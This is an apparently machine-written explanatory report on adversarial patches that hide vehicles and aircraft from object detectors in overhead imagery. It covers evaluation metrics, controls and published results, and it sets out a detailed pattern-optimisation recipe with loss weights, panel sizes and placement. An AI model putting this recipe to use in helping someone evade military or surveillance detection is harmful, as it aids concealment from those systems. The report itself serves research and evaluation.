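# Adversarial camouflage against satellite and drone imagery

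## Overhead images, automatic detectors and patterns made to fool them

Adversarial camouflage is paint, a printed panel or an added object with a pattern that makes an image-recognition model miss or mislabel a vehicle. It targets software, unlike ordinary military camouflage, which works on the human eye. Its designer computes the pattern by adjusting the colours step by step until a model's output is wrong. This report covers its use against overhead imagery, meaning images of the ground taken from a drone, an aircraft or a satellite.

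Such a disguise is useful only because models now sort much of that imagery before people see it. Models are used because of the volume of imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses overhead imagery for the US government and armed forces, expects that its data may triple within five to ten years, according to its undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its Maven system finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as the agency's director, counted 20,000 active Maven users and mentioned millions of detections a day. Ukraine runs a comparable system on drone video. It processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies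 to train their own AI models*, a release that the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August 2026. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, which makes the 70% hard to judge.

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) described the weak point in this arrangement, where a model searches drone footage and an operator confirms or rejects what it finds. The model can cut the manual work by several orders of magnitude, but the operator never receives the vehicles it misses. Some systems may have no operator at that stage. The Ukrainian ministry also describes unmanned systems that enter an area, find a target on their own and act on it.

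### What a detector puts out

A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many experiments on adversarial camouflage use detectors of the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which produce all their boxes in a single pass through the network. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the second version, YOLOv2, works. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 13 by 13 cells. For each cell, the network predicts five candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an objectness score, which is the confidence that the box contains any object, and a score for every class.

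That makes 845 candidates for one small picture, most of them on empty ground. The software then discards every candidate whose score is below a user-chosen threshold and removes duplicates on the same object. (Some other detectors have no separate objectness score and rely on the class scores alone.) To hide a truck, a pattern therefore has to lower the score of every candidate box that fits the truck, because the detector still finds it if one box stays above the threshold.

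Adhikari and colleagues tested a detector on an image of jet fighters, with the confidence threshold set at 0.4. When a square of random noise covered a small part of each aircraft, the detector still drew boxes around all the jets but one, with confidences from 0.45 to 0.78; the jet it missed scored 0.23. When a computed pattern replaced the noise, one jet scored 0.14, the rest scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and no boxes appeared. A suspicious user could lower the threshold to 0.2, which would recover the jet missed under random noise but none of those with the computed pattern. A threshold of 0.1 would recover one jet with the computed pattern, probably along with many false alarms elsewhere.

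### Ground sample distance

The detail available to a detector depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper picture. Orbital Radar's *Ground Sample Distance* gives the formula as the size of a pixel on the sensor times the altitude, divided by the focal length of the lens. For a small drone whose camera has sensor pixels 2.4 micrometres wide and a focal length of 8.8 millimetres, each pixel covers about 2.7 cm of ground from 100 metres up.

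Pictures from aircraft are usually coarser than that. The images in *Vehicle Detection in Aerial Images* (2018) were taken from an aeroplane about 330 metres above the Dutch city of Enschede and have a ground sample distance of 10 cm. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues, 2016) rescales overhead pictures from six sources to 15 cm per pixel, at which a car measures 24 to 48 pixels.

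In images from a good commercial satellite, each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground. The six WorldView Legion satellites, which orbit at 518 km, reach 34 cm in their black-and-white band when they look straight down, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. In their colour bands a pixel covers 1.36 metres, which matters for any disguise that depends on colour.

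### How researchers score a detector

Mundhenk and colleagues tested their detector on ten scenes in Utah that contained 260 cars. It found 250 and drew 20 wrong boxes, including duplicates. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, here 250 out of 270, or 92.6%. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds, here 250 out of 260, or 96.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 94%, and it is low whenever either is low.

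All three figures change with the threshold, since a lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision removes that dependence by summarizing the precision-recall curve across all thresholds, and mean average precision is its mean over all classes. Camouflage that hides a vehicle mainly lowers recall. If the detector mistakes a truck for a bus, its recall on trucks and its precision on buses both fall.

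The scores also depend on which predicted boxes the tester counts as correct. Mundhenk and colleagues counted a car as found if at least half of it lay inside a box. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, required the correct class and an overlap of at least 0.5, defined as the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Van Etten's images were also harder, because they came from drones at widely varying heights and angles, and half of the labelled objects in the full training set were no more than 34 pixels across. Without any camouflage, Van Etten's detector reached an F1 of 0.72 for cars and only 0.43 for trucks. A detector this weak may miss a painted truck for reasons unrelated to the paint.

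### Adversarial examples and patches

The idea of fooling a model on purpose came from work on image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label and draw no boxes. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found that they could change a network's answer more or less at will by altering a picture too slightly for people to see. They named such pictures adversarial examples. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), x is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly, and x̃ is a picture it labels wrongly even though the distance between the two, ‖x − x̃‖, is very small.

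Random specks rarely have this effect, so the attacker uses the network's mathematics to calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the score of the wrong label. The attacker then shifts all the pixels accordingly and repeats the process, keeping each pixel within a small distance ε of its original value.

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the vulnerability to features of the training data that predict the right label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A network trained for accuracy will use these features, so an attacker can fool it by adding ones associated with a different label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are useful. This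 matters for camouflage because, if the weakness lies in the data, detectors trained on similar data may well share it, and a camouflage pattern made to fool one has some chance of fooling another.

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes digital attacks, which alter the image after the camera has taken it, from physical attacks, which alter the object or the imaging process beforehand. Digital attacks that make faint changes to every pixel are of little use for hiding a truck, because the person hiding it cannot edit the other side's images. Such changes also generally fail in the physical world, because they cover the whole image and are too slight for a camera to pick up.

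*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by dropping the limit ε on how far a pixel may move and limiting the area of the change instead. The pattern could take any colours inside a small region, and the rest of the scene stayed as it was. Such a pattern is called an adversarial patch if it makes a model err when it appears in the picture. Patches suit physical use because their colours can be as strong as a printer allows and the same print works in many scenes. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

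The classifier in that demonstration was one of the five that Brown and colleagues had used to compute the sticker. This made it a white-box attack, in which the designer has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack the designer has neither. The designer can then send the model many test pictures and study the outputs, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and rely on transfer. A pattern transfers when it works on a model, or in a setting, for which its designer did not optimise it. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by computing a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on another company's recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from an enemy's software can seldom inspect that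 software or send it pictures, and so depends on transfer.

### Three ways of hiding

Armies have traditionally hidden vehicles by blending them into the background. Drab paint, nets and cut branches make a truck's colours and texture more like those of the ground, and bold irregular shapes break up its outline. The practice spread to guns and vehicles in the First World War, when aircraft began to watch the front. Blending can work on a detector as well as on a person, since both depend on contrast and outline. However, it is laborious. Adhikari and colleagues point out that nets are hard to put over an aircraft or a building quickly and may still leave a recognisable shape.

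Imitation leaves an object visible but makes it look like something else. A canvas frame makes a tank look like a lorry, and an inflatable dummy passes for a tank.

An adversarial pattern exploits the features that a model has learned, and it need not fool a person. An analyst who looks at a truck with a garish panel on its roof still sees a truck, and may notice it sooner because of the panel. Brown and colleagues did not consider this a great obstacle, since many models run without anyone checking each input, and people who noticed a patch might take it for art. A pattern meant to hide an object from a model can also make the model mistake it for something else. When Thys and colleagues computed a patch to lower the score for the class "person", one version looked rather like a teddy bear, and the detector reported "teddy bear".

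Unlike a camouflage net, which can be used without knowing who is watching, an adversarial pattern depends on the detector being the same as, or similar to, the model its designer used. It offers no protection against a person who looks through the raw images.

### From stickers to aircraft

Before 2017, most work on adversarial examples dealt with small or invisible changes. Some researchers had made physical attacks, such as printed spectacle frames that deceived face recognition, but they had to design each pair for one wearer. Brown and colleagues' patch did not depend on the scene, and anyone could print a copy.

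Classifiers were still the target, and a sticker that is more conspicuous than everything else in a picture does not necessarily stop a detector from boxing the other objects. Others soon attacked detectors too, mostly using stop signs, which all look alike. Thys and colleagues tried to hide people, who vary in clothing, build and posture. When they pasted a computed patch onto people in a standard set of photographs, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without the patch, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise. They also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 cm square. It seemed to work quite well, but they reported no success rate for this test.

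A year later, Adhikari and colleagues applied this method to parked military aircraft and airliners in overhead images. Most of them worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and two worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Earlier work had computed patches that made a classifier label a warship as civilian, but they knew of no patches designed to prevent detection from the air. Their patches hid most of the aircraft from a YOLOv2 detector while covering only a small part of each one. They tested the patches only by adding them to existing images. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, but had not yet placed one on an aircraft.

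## Deciding what counts as hidden

A pattern can fool a detector in several ways, only some of which hide the vehicle, and researchers disagree on which to count. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, found that papers differ so much in their detectors, images and measures that their published figures are hard to compare fairly. One paper they cover counts an attack as a success only when every detection box in an image disappears. By that rule, a pattern that hides nine of the ten trucks in a photograph fails, even though its success rate is 90% when each truck is counted separately. An assessor should therefore decide what "hidden" means before looking at any results.

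### Five possible outcomes

Someone hiding a vehicle wants the detector to draw no box around it. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) calls this object vanishing and distinguishes it from making the detector mislabel an object or detect one that isn't there.

If the detector gives the vehicle the wrong class, the bounding box still appears. The error hides the vehicle only when the user has filtered the results by class. A truck labeled "bus" drops out of a search for trucks, but not out of a search for all vehicles.

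Lower confidence has no effect until the score falls below the user's threshold.

It is harder to judge whether an object is hidden when the detector draws a box in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, pasted computed patches onto pictures of people and sorted the failures into missing boxes, boxes on the patch and boxes elsewhere. On the detector YOLO11s, the patch succeeded in 78.3% of cases, nearly all of them missing boxes. GDINO-Tiny, which detects objects that match a text description, failed on 62.1% of a set of street pictures, but it drew no box in only 8.8%. In the other failures, it drew a box on the patch or somewhere else.

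Liang and colleagues consider a missing box less dangerous than a misplaced one, because the software that receives the output can detect that it is empty, while a misplaced box looks like a correct one. That makes sense for a robot that expects a person in front of it. In a search of overhead imagery, the missing box is more dangerous. Most of the ground is empty, so an empty result is normal and nobody checks it again, whereas a slightly misplaced box still leads an analyst to roughly the right spot.

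A box can also count as a failure when it is only slightly out of place. Under the usual rule, which requires an overlap of 0.5, a box of the right size fails once it is shifted lengthwise by a third of the vehicle's length, or 2.5 metres for a 7.5-metre truck. Anyone who opened the image would still see the truck. When Liang and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, one model's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although it still drew a box every time.

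Finally, a pattern can make the detector report vehicles that do not exist. The real vehicle is still detected, so it is hidden only if there are too many boxes for anyone to check. False boxes also lower average precision, which can make a pattern seem better at hiding vehicles than it is. For this reason, *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) deletes false boxes that overlap the patch before computing the score.

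### Who has to be fooled

Most digital tests measure whether one detector misses a vehicle in one image. Video is a harder test. At 25 frames a second, a minute of drone footage contains 1,500 frames, so a pattern that fails in 2% of them produces 30 detection boxes. The chance of escaping detection in every frame can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the misses come in runs. Whether 30 boxes matter depends on the user's software, which may raise an alert at the first box or only after several in a row.

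A success rate over video frames is also a poor way to compare two patterns, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), because the distance, angle and light may have differed between the two films. The paper's experiment instead shows each patch on a screen, with life-size cardboard figures as targets, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that counting frames also ignores how often the detector would have missed the object anyway.

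If a human analyst sees only what the detector has boxed, the pattern has to prevent a box in practically every frame, because a single box, even a mislabeled or misplaced one, may be enough to make the analyst look. If the analyst looks through the raw images, the pattern gives no protection. A panel may also trigger a patch detector, a model trained to find adversarial patches.

### Would a tarpaulin do as well?

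Any panel on a roof covers part of what the detector uses to recognise a vehicle. To measure this effect, the tester runs a size-matched control, putting a non-adversarial panel of the same size in the same position and counting how many vehicles the detector misses. Someone hiding a truck cares only about the total effect, but if a plain sheet achieves most of it, the sheet is the better choice because it is cheaper and works without knowledge of the other side's detector.

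Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, ran this control on every model they tested. They placed computed decals two metres wide on vehicles in simulated overhead images, then repeated the test with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the computed decals hid between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles, and the ordinary decal hid between 1.1% and 4.9%. In the worst case, on a detector called FCOS, the figures were 5.3% and 4.9%, so computing the pattern added almost nothing. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between a half and nine tenths of the raw success to the effect of the ordinary decal. Their figures for another detector, Faster R-CNN, give only about a third, which is still a substantial share.

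Covering a vehicle can make it easier to find. In the same simulation, a model that labels pixels instead of drawing boxes often missed much of a box truck's plain body. Adding a grey square to the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of the views.

Shrestha and colleagues subtract the control's success rate from the pattern's and call the difference net success. Liang and colleagues object that subtraction understates the pattern's effect when the control already hides a lot, so they count only the images in which the model still finds the target behind a grey panel. If a grey panel hides 60 vehicles out of 100 and a computed one hides the same 60 and 30 more, subtraction gives 30 points, while Liang's method gives 75%, because the pattern defeated 30 of the 40 remaining detections. Liang's method can leave few images to count. For one of their models, only 305 of 999 street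 pictures qualified. The two figures measure different things, but readers can at least calculate net success when a paper gives the raw rates for both panels.

### Four measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of vehicles that the detector finds without the pattern and misses with it. Let A be the set of vehicles found in the clean images, and let fᵢ be 1 if the detector misses vehicle i once the pattern is on it and 0 if not. Then

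ASR = (1/|A|) · Σ fᵢ, summed over the vehicles in A.

The drop in mean average precision (mAP) is the mAP without the pattern minus the mAP with it. It reflects false and misplaced boxes as well as missing ones, so a large drop does not prove that vehicles went undetected. Some papers average only over classes, while Nguyen and colleagues also average over several overlap thresholds, so mAP scores from different papers may not be comparable.

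Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, introduced two measures that use the objectness score directly. For a car that scores s without the pattern and ŝ with it, the relative reduction is (s − ŝ)/s. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the mean of this figure over all the cars in the test images. It requires the same image with and without the pattern, which is easy in a digital test and practically impossible outdoors. For physical tests, Du and colleagues use the objectness score ratio instead:

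OSR = (mean ŝ over the frames with the pattern) ÷ (mean s over the frames without it).

A strong pattern gives a high AORR or a low OSR.

### Scores and thresholds

Neither of these score-based measures uses a threshold, so neither shows how many vehicles the detector stopped reporting. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still reports a car whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a reduction of 42%, but misses one whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a reduction of only 25%.

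Averages over video have the same weakness. Suppose that without a pattern, a car scores 0.9 in every frame. One panel lowers the score to 0.45 in every frame, and another lowers it to zero in half the frames and leaves it at 0.9 in the rest. Both have an OSR of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first panel hides the car all the time and the second only half the time. Du and colleagues also report a normalised detection rate, which is much closer to what someone hiding a car wants to know. It is the share of frames above the threshold with the pattern divided by the share without it, so it would be 0 for the first panel and 0.5 for the second.

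Real results are often close to the threshold. In Shrestha and colleagues' examples of a successful decal, the vehicles scored 0.57 to 0.90 without the decal and 0.42 to 0.49 with it. These count as successes because the threshold was 0.5. A user who set it at 0.4 would still detect the vehicles. Du and colleagues photographed a car whose score fell further, from 0.914 to 0.288, and two others whose scores fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. A threshold of 0.3 would still detect the last two.

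### Working through a digital test

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report enough figures to apply these questions to a real result. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead pictures of cars and pasted panels into images of a street taken from about 40 metres up. One design is an A0-sized roof panel (1189 by 841 mm). Another surrounds the car with three strips on the ground, and a third keeps only the left and right strips. For each design, they compared a random pattern with two optimised ones, one of them optimised with simulated fog, rain, snow and changes of light. They tested all the patterns on ordinary images and on images with simulated weather.

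| Design | Pattern | mAP, ordinary | AORR, ordinary | mAP, weather | AORR, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | – | 56.22 | – | 34.15 | – |
| Roof | Random | 20.01 | 29.06 | 16.48 | 34.75 |
| Roof | Optimised | 5.98 | 72.59 | 7.07 | 64.09 |
| Roof | Optimised with weather | 4.10 | 53.76 | 6.38 | 54.44 |
| Three strips | Random | 27.28 | 20.65 | 18.01 | 10.73 |
| Three strips | Optimised | 7.46 | 85.51 | 9.52 | 78.02 |
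| Three strips | Optimised with weather | 4.93 | 79.37 | 6.57 | 71.80 |
| Two side strips | Random | 39.65 | 15.66 | 28.86 | 28.49 |
| Two side strips | Optimised | 10.85 | 67.43 | 13.50 | 62.43 |
| Two side strips | Optimised with weather | 5.54 | 66.46 | 12.28 | 59.36 |

*All figures are percentages from Woo and Lee's digital test. A stronger pattern has a lower mAP and a higher AORR.*

On ordinary images, the optimised roof panel cuts the mAP from 56.22 to 5.98, a loss of 50 points. The random panel cuts it to 20.01, so covering the roof accounts for about 36 of the 50 points and the optimisation adds 14. Simulated weather with no panel lowers the mAP by 22 points, more than the optimisation adds. The random pattern accounts for 29 of the 49 points lost with three strips, and 17 of the 45 lost with two side strips.

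Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering or placement. This is true of only the two side strips when measured by mAP, but of all three designs when measured by AORR. On the roof, for instance, AORR shows the random panel reducing the scores by 29% and the optimised one by 73%.

The subtraction somewhat understates the roof panel's effect, because the random version had left only 20 points of mAP to remove. As a share of the mAP left by the random pattern, the three designs are almost equal, each removing between 70% and 73%. So the optimisation clearly has an effect. It is still unclear how the optimised designs compare with a tarpaulin, because a random pattern may confuse the detector more or less than a plain sheet does.

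### Does simulated weather help?

Woo and Lee also conclude that adding weather to the optimisation does not help and may weaken the pattern. They base this on AORR, which is lower for the weather-trained pattern in all six comparisons (three designs, each on two sets of test images). But mAP is also lower in all six, which means a stronger attack, so the two measures give opposite rankings of the training methods. With the side strips on ordinary images, training with weather barely lowers AORR, from 67.43 to 66.46, but roughly halves mAP, from 10.85 to 5.54.

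This can happen because a few very deep reductions can produce a large average. If ten cars all score 0.9, a pattern that lowers eight of them to zero and leaves two unchanged has an AORR of 80%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it hides only those eight. A pattern that lowers all ten to 0.4 hides every car at that threshold, although its AORR is 56%. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether Woo and Lee's patterns differ in this way, and misplaced or false boxes could also have lowered the mAP.

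Du and colleagues had made the same comparison earlier with the same type of detector. Their roof panel for a side street had an AORR of 71% without weather training and 60% with it. Average precision was also better without weather training, so their two measures agree, unlike Woo and Lee's. Luck may also have affected the results. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated their optimisations from different random starting points, the order of two patterns reversed on one of their models. Woo and Lee's result is too weak to show that weather simulation is useless, and someone who cares about missed vehicles would give more weight to the mAP column.

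### A checklist for reading a result

- Baseline accuracy: how many of the vehicles did the model find with no pattern present? The largest net success in Shrestha and colleagues' tests, about 60 percentage points, was on a model that had found only 678 of 2,534 vehicle views to begin with.
- Size-matched control: did the testers try another panel of the same size in the same position, and was it plain, random or an ordinary printed design?
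- Threshold: which confidence score and which overlap separated a hit from a miss, and would the vehicle stay hidden if the user lowered the confidence threshold?
- Vehicles and scenes: how many different ones did the test include, as opposed to frames? Those 2,534 views show three vehicles. Du and colleagues filmed thousands of frames outdoors, also with three cars, and Woo and Lee's outdoor table reprints those results, so the two papers amount to one outdoor test.
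- Range of scales: from what heights, or at what ground sample distances, did the pattern work? Seen from almost directly above, one of Shrestha and colleagues' decals defeated a pixel-labelling model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

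## Computing a printable pattern

Most researchers who compute patterns against overhead imagery start from the method that Thys and colleagues devised to hide people. It works much like training a neural network, except that the designer adjusts the pattern's pixels instead of the network's parameters, which stay fixed.

### The optimisation loop

The designer first runs the detector on a set of images without any pattern and keeps the boxes it draws. These boxes show where to put the pattern, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Each round then has four steps:

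1. Software pastes the current pattern, which starts as random colours, onto every boxed vehicle in a batch of images.
2. The detector processes the images and puts out its boxes and scores.
3. The software combines the scores with some properties of the pattern into one number, the loss, which is low if the pattern hides the vehicles and would print well.
4. The software works backwards through the detector to calculate how the loss would change if each pixel of the pattern were slightly lighter or darker. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

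Papers usually write the first step as

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(P),

where x is the original image, P is the pattern and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 where the pattern lies and 0 elsewhere, so the formula replaces the image inside that area and leaves the rest alone. The fourth step is P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P, where L is the loss and η is the size of the step.

T stands for random changes to the pattern before pasting. Thys and colleagues rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, resized it, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise, because a printed pattern looks slightly different in each photograph. Optimising for the average effect over such changes is called expectation over transformation. The choice of changes affects the design. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patterns through the full 360 degrees, since an aircraft seen from above can point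 in any direction, and their finished patterns were mostly circular shapes.

The choice of training images also matters. Thys and colleagues expected a pattern to work better if it was trained on footage of the place where it would be used. Du and colleagues trained their patterns on 780 images of a side street and 500 of a car park, then tested them at the same two sites. The patterns may therefore work less well elsewhere.

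The computing is cheap. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours per pattern on a single consumer graphics card.

### The three parts of the loss

Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee use the same loss,

L(P) = max S + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P),

with weights δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5.

S is the set of objectness scores in the image, and the first term is the highest of them. If that score is below the user's threshold, the detector reports nothing. An average over all candidate boxes would be of little use, because most lie on empty ground and already score close to zero.

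But the software then learns from only one box per image. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, instead take the mean score of all the objects that the detector still reports. They credit this change for their stronger patterns. On the detector Faster R-CNN, their pattern lowered average precision to 32.9%, compared with 46.9% for one made by Thys and colleagues' method. On YOLOv5n, however, their pattern was weaker, at 83.9% compared with 77.2%. The mean can also be low while one vehicle in ten still scores highly, which matters to someone hiding a convoy.

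The second term is the non-printability score. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Without a penalty, the software may settle on a vivid green that comes out duller on paper, and the camera then photographs a pattern that nobody optimised. The score adds up, over all pixels p, the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable colours:

NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖, with the minimum over all c in C.

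Suppose a pixel has the red, green and blue values (0, 1, 0) and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.8, 0.2). The distance between them is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, so the pixel adds 0.3 to the score.

It is unclear how much this term contributes. Woo and Lee kept its weight fixed and left its effect to future work. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) omits the term, and its printed patterns still hid model aircraft from many detectors.

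Total variation, the third term, penalises abrupt changes of colour. It compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(P) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A plain sheet scores zero. On a fine black-and-white chequerboard, with black as 0 and white as 1, nearly every pixel adds √2. Without this penalty, the pattern tends to turn into speckle, and a camera cannot capture sharp contrasts between tiny neighbouring dots. Both penalties, as written, grow with the number of pixels in the pattern, so a weight of 2.5 in one paper may smooth a pattern more than the same weight in another.

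### How much smoothing helps

Woo and Lee varied the weight γ for their three-strip design, optimised with simulated weather, and measured the average objectness reduction in digital tests.

| Smoothness weight γ | Reduction, ordinary images | Reduction, simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 72% |
| 4.0 | 76% | 69% |
| 5.5 | 73% | 67% |
| 20 | 54% | 56% |
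| 40 | 47% | 53% |

The exact weight matters little between 1 and 4, but leaving the term out removes more than half of the effect. Woo and Lee attribute this to the pattern lacking the regular structure it needs for physical use, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the test involved no printing. Resizing may be the cause. Woo and Lee store each strip as 400 by 25 pixels, paste it into a photograph and then shrink the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves far fewer pixels for the strip. Fine detail then blends or drops out, slightly differently in each image.

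At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they still reduced the scores by 47%. A random pattern in the same position reduced them by only 21%. A well-chosen colour with hardly any pattern can therefore produce more than half of the best result, and random noise was too weak a control for this design. Comparing the computed pattern with plain strips in several colours would show what the pattern adds.

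Lian and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with printed patterns in the *CBA* experiments, where they tried weights from 0 to 150 on 18 model aircraft and settled on 1.5. A designer can also limit fine detail by giving the pattern fewer pixels. In the 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues compared patterns of 150 by 150 and 50 by 50 pixels and found little difference on most detectors. However, the coarser pattern worked better against Swin Transformer, lowering average precision to 73.6%, compared with 86.5% for the finer one, and worse against SSD, at 25.1% compared with 13.5%. They chose the coarser pattern because they expected it to lose less in printing.

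### Suppressing a detection or changing its class

The loss can target the class score instead of the objectness score, so that the detector still draws a box but gives it the wrong label. Thys and colleagues' best pattern lowered objectness and left only 26% of people detected. A pattern that lowered only the score for "person" left 78% detected, not much better than random noise, and one that lowered the product of the two scores left 39%.

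The class loss also tends to raise the score of one class as it lowers that of another, as with the pattern that the detector reported as a teddy bear. Such a pattern is less likely to transfer to a detector whose training data contained no teddy bears.

Van Etten tried the same three losses on buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images. The class loss was meant to make the detector mistake one type of vehicle for another, such as a car for a truck. Three of the 24 patterns can be compared directly because each covered a fifth of the vehicle's area and was 40% opaque. Without a pattern, the detector's mean F1 was 0.55. The objectness loss lowered it to 0.44, the class loss to 0.49 and the product of the two to 0.43.

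A larger, nearly opaque class pattern did much better, lowering F1 to 0.29, the same as a similar pattern made with the objectness loss. But Van Etten counted a detection as correct only if the class was right, so a car labelled "truck" lowers F1 as much as a missed car does. The two patterns could therefore have the same score even if one hides vehicles and the other only relabels them.

A third kind of loss moves the detector's box. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, reduce the overlap between the original box and the new one until the two no longer touch. An earlier loss tried to stretch every box over the whole image. Changes to a small area cannot do that, so this part of the loss stayed large and outweighed the part aimed at the class. Sun and colleagues' method makes faint changes to selected parts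 of existing images, so it is a digital attack and does not produce a pattern for printing. They also count an overlap below 0.5 as a success, although the vehicle may still be detected.

### The Dutch study of aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues applied the loop to parked aircraft in 2020, with the highest objectness score as the main term of the loss. Their images came from DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 overhead pictures from Google Earth and satellites. They cut these into tiles of 1024 by 1024 pixels and used 2,200 tiles with aircraft to compute the patterns and another 850 to test them. The detector was a YOLOv2 model already trained on DOTA. They treated its detections in the clean tiles, at a threshold of 0.4, as the ground truth. Average precision without a pattern was 100% by definition, and aircraft the detector had missed from the start did not count as hidden.

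The study tested five designs, each against random noise of the same size in the same place. Its text gives figures for three of the designs.

| Design | Width and height, as a share of the aircraft's box | Average precision, random noise | Average precision, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

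On a jet with a bounding box 15 metres across, the large pattern would be 3 metres wide and the small one 1.5 metres. If the user sets the detection threshold so that 80% of detections are correct, the large pattern hides every aircraft. But even random noise of that size cuts average precision almost in half.

Adhikari and colleagues consider the small pattern more powerful relative to its noise control, because its computed colours lower average precision by a further 56 points, compared with 47 for the large one. Subtraction again ignores how much precision was left to remove after the control. The large pattern removed 89% of the remaining 52 points, while the small one removed 60% of 94. The small pattern's result is still more impressive in practice, because the pattern covers only 1% of the box and the same area of noise does almost nothing.

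The fourth design split the small pattern into two, each 7.5% of the box's width and height, which might suit an uneven surface. It worked no better than a single one. The fifth was a small pattern in muted colours, meant to attract less attention from people and from patch detectors. For this design, the researchers added a colourfulness penalty to the loss, based on a study in which people had rated pictures. The penalty is zero for pure grey and rises with the strength and variety of the colours. The muted pattern was much less effective than the colourful one, and the researchers concluded that colour is important for fooling the detector.

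Van Etten's later results don't support that as a general rule. Two of the patterns in that study were fully opaque and covered a quarter of the vehicle's area. The grey one lowered F1 to 0.25 and the coloured one to 0.28. The two studies differ in their detectors, images and targets, and a penalty on colour is not the same as a grey palette. It would be useful to know which result holds for satellites, because their colour bands are coarser than their black-and-white band.

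In the Dutch study, Adhikari and colleagues also tested the large pattern after shrinking it to the size of the small one. The shrunken pattern lowered average precision by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56 points for the pattern computed at that size. A designer who wants a pattern to work at more than one size therefore has to include random resizing in the loop.

Later studies addressed several questions this one left open. Du and colleagues printed their patterns and put them on real cars, and Lian and colleagues extended the tests on aircraft from one detector to ten and then to twenty.

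### On the vehicle, beside it or underneath

A panel beside a vehicle can be easier to use than one on it, because the vehicle needs no changes. In Du and colleagues' ground design, the driver parks between three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, that form three sides of a rectangle.

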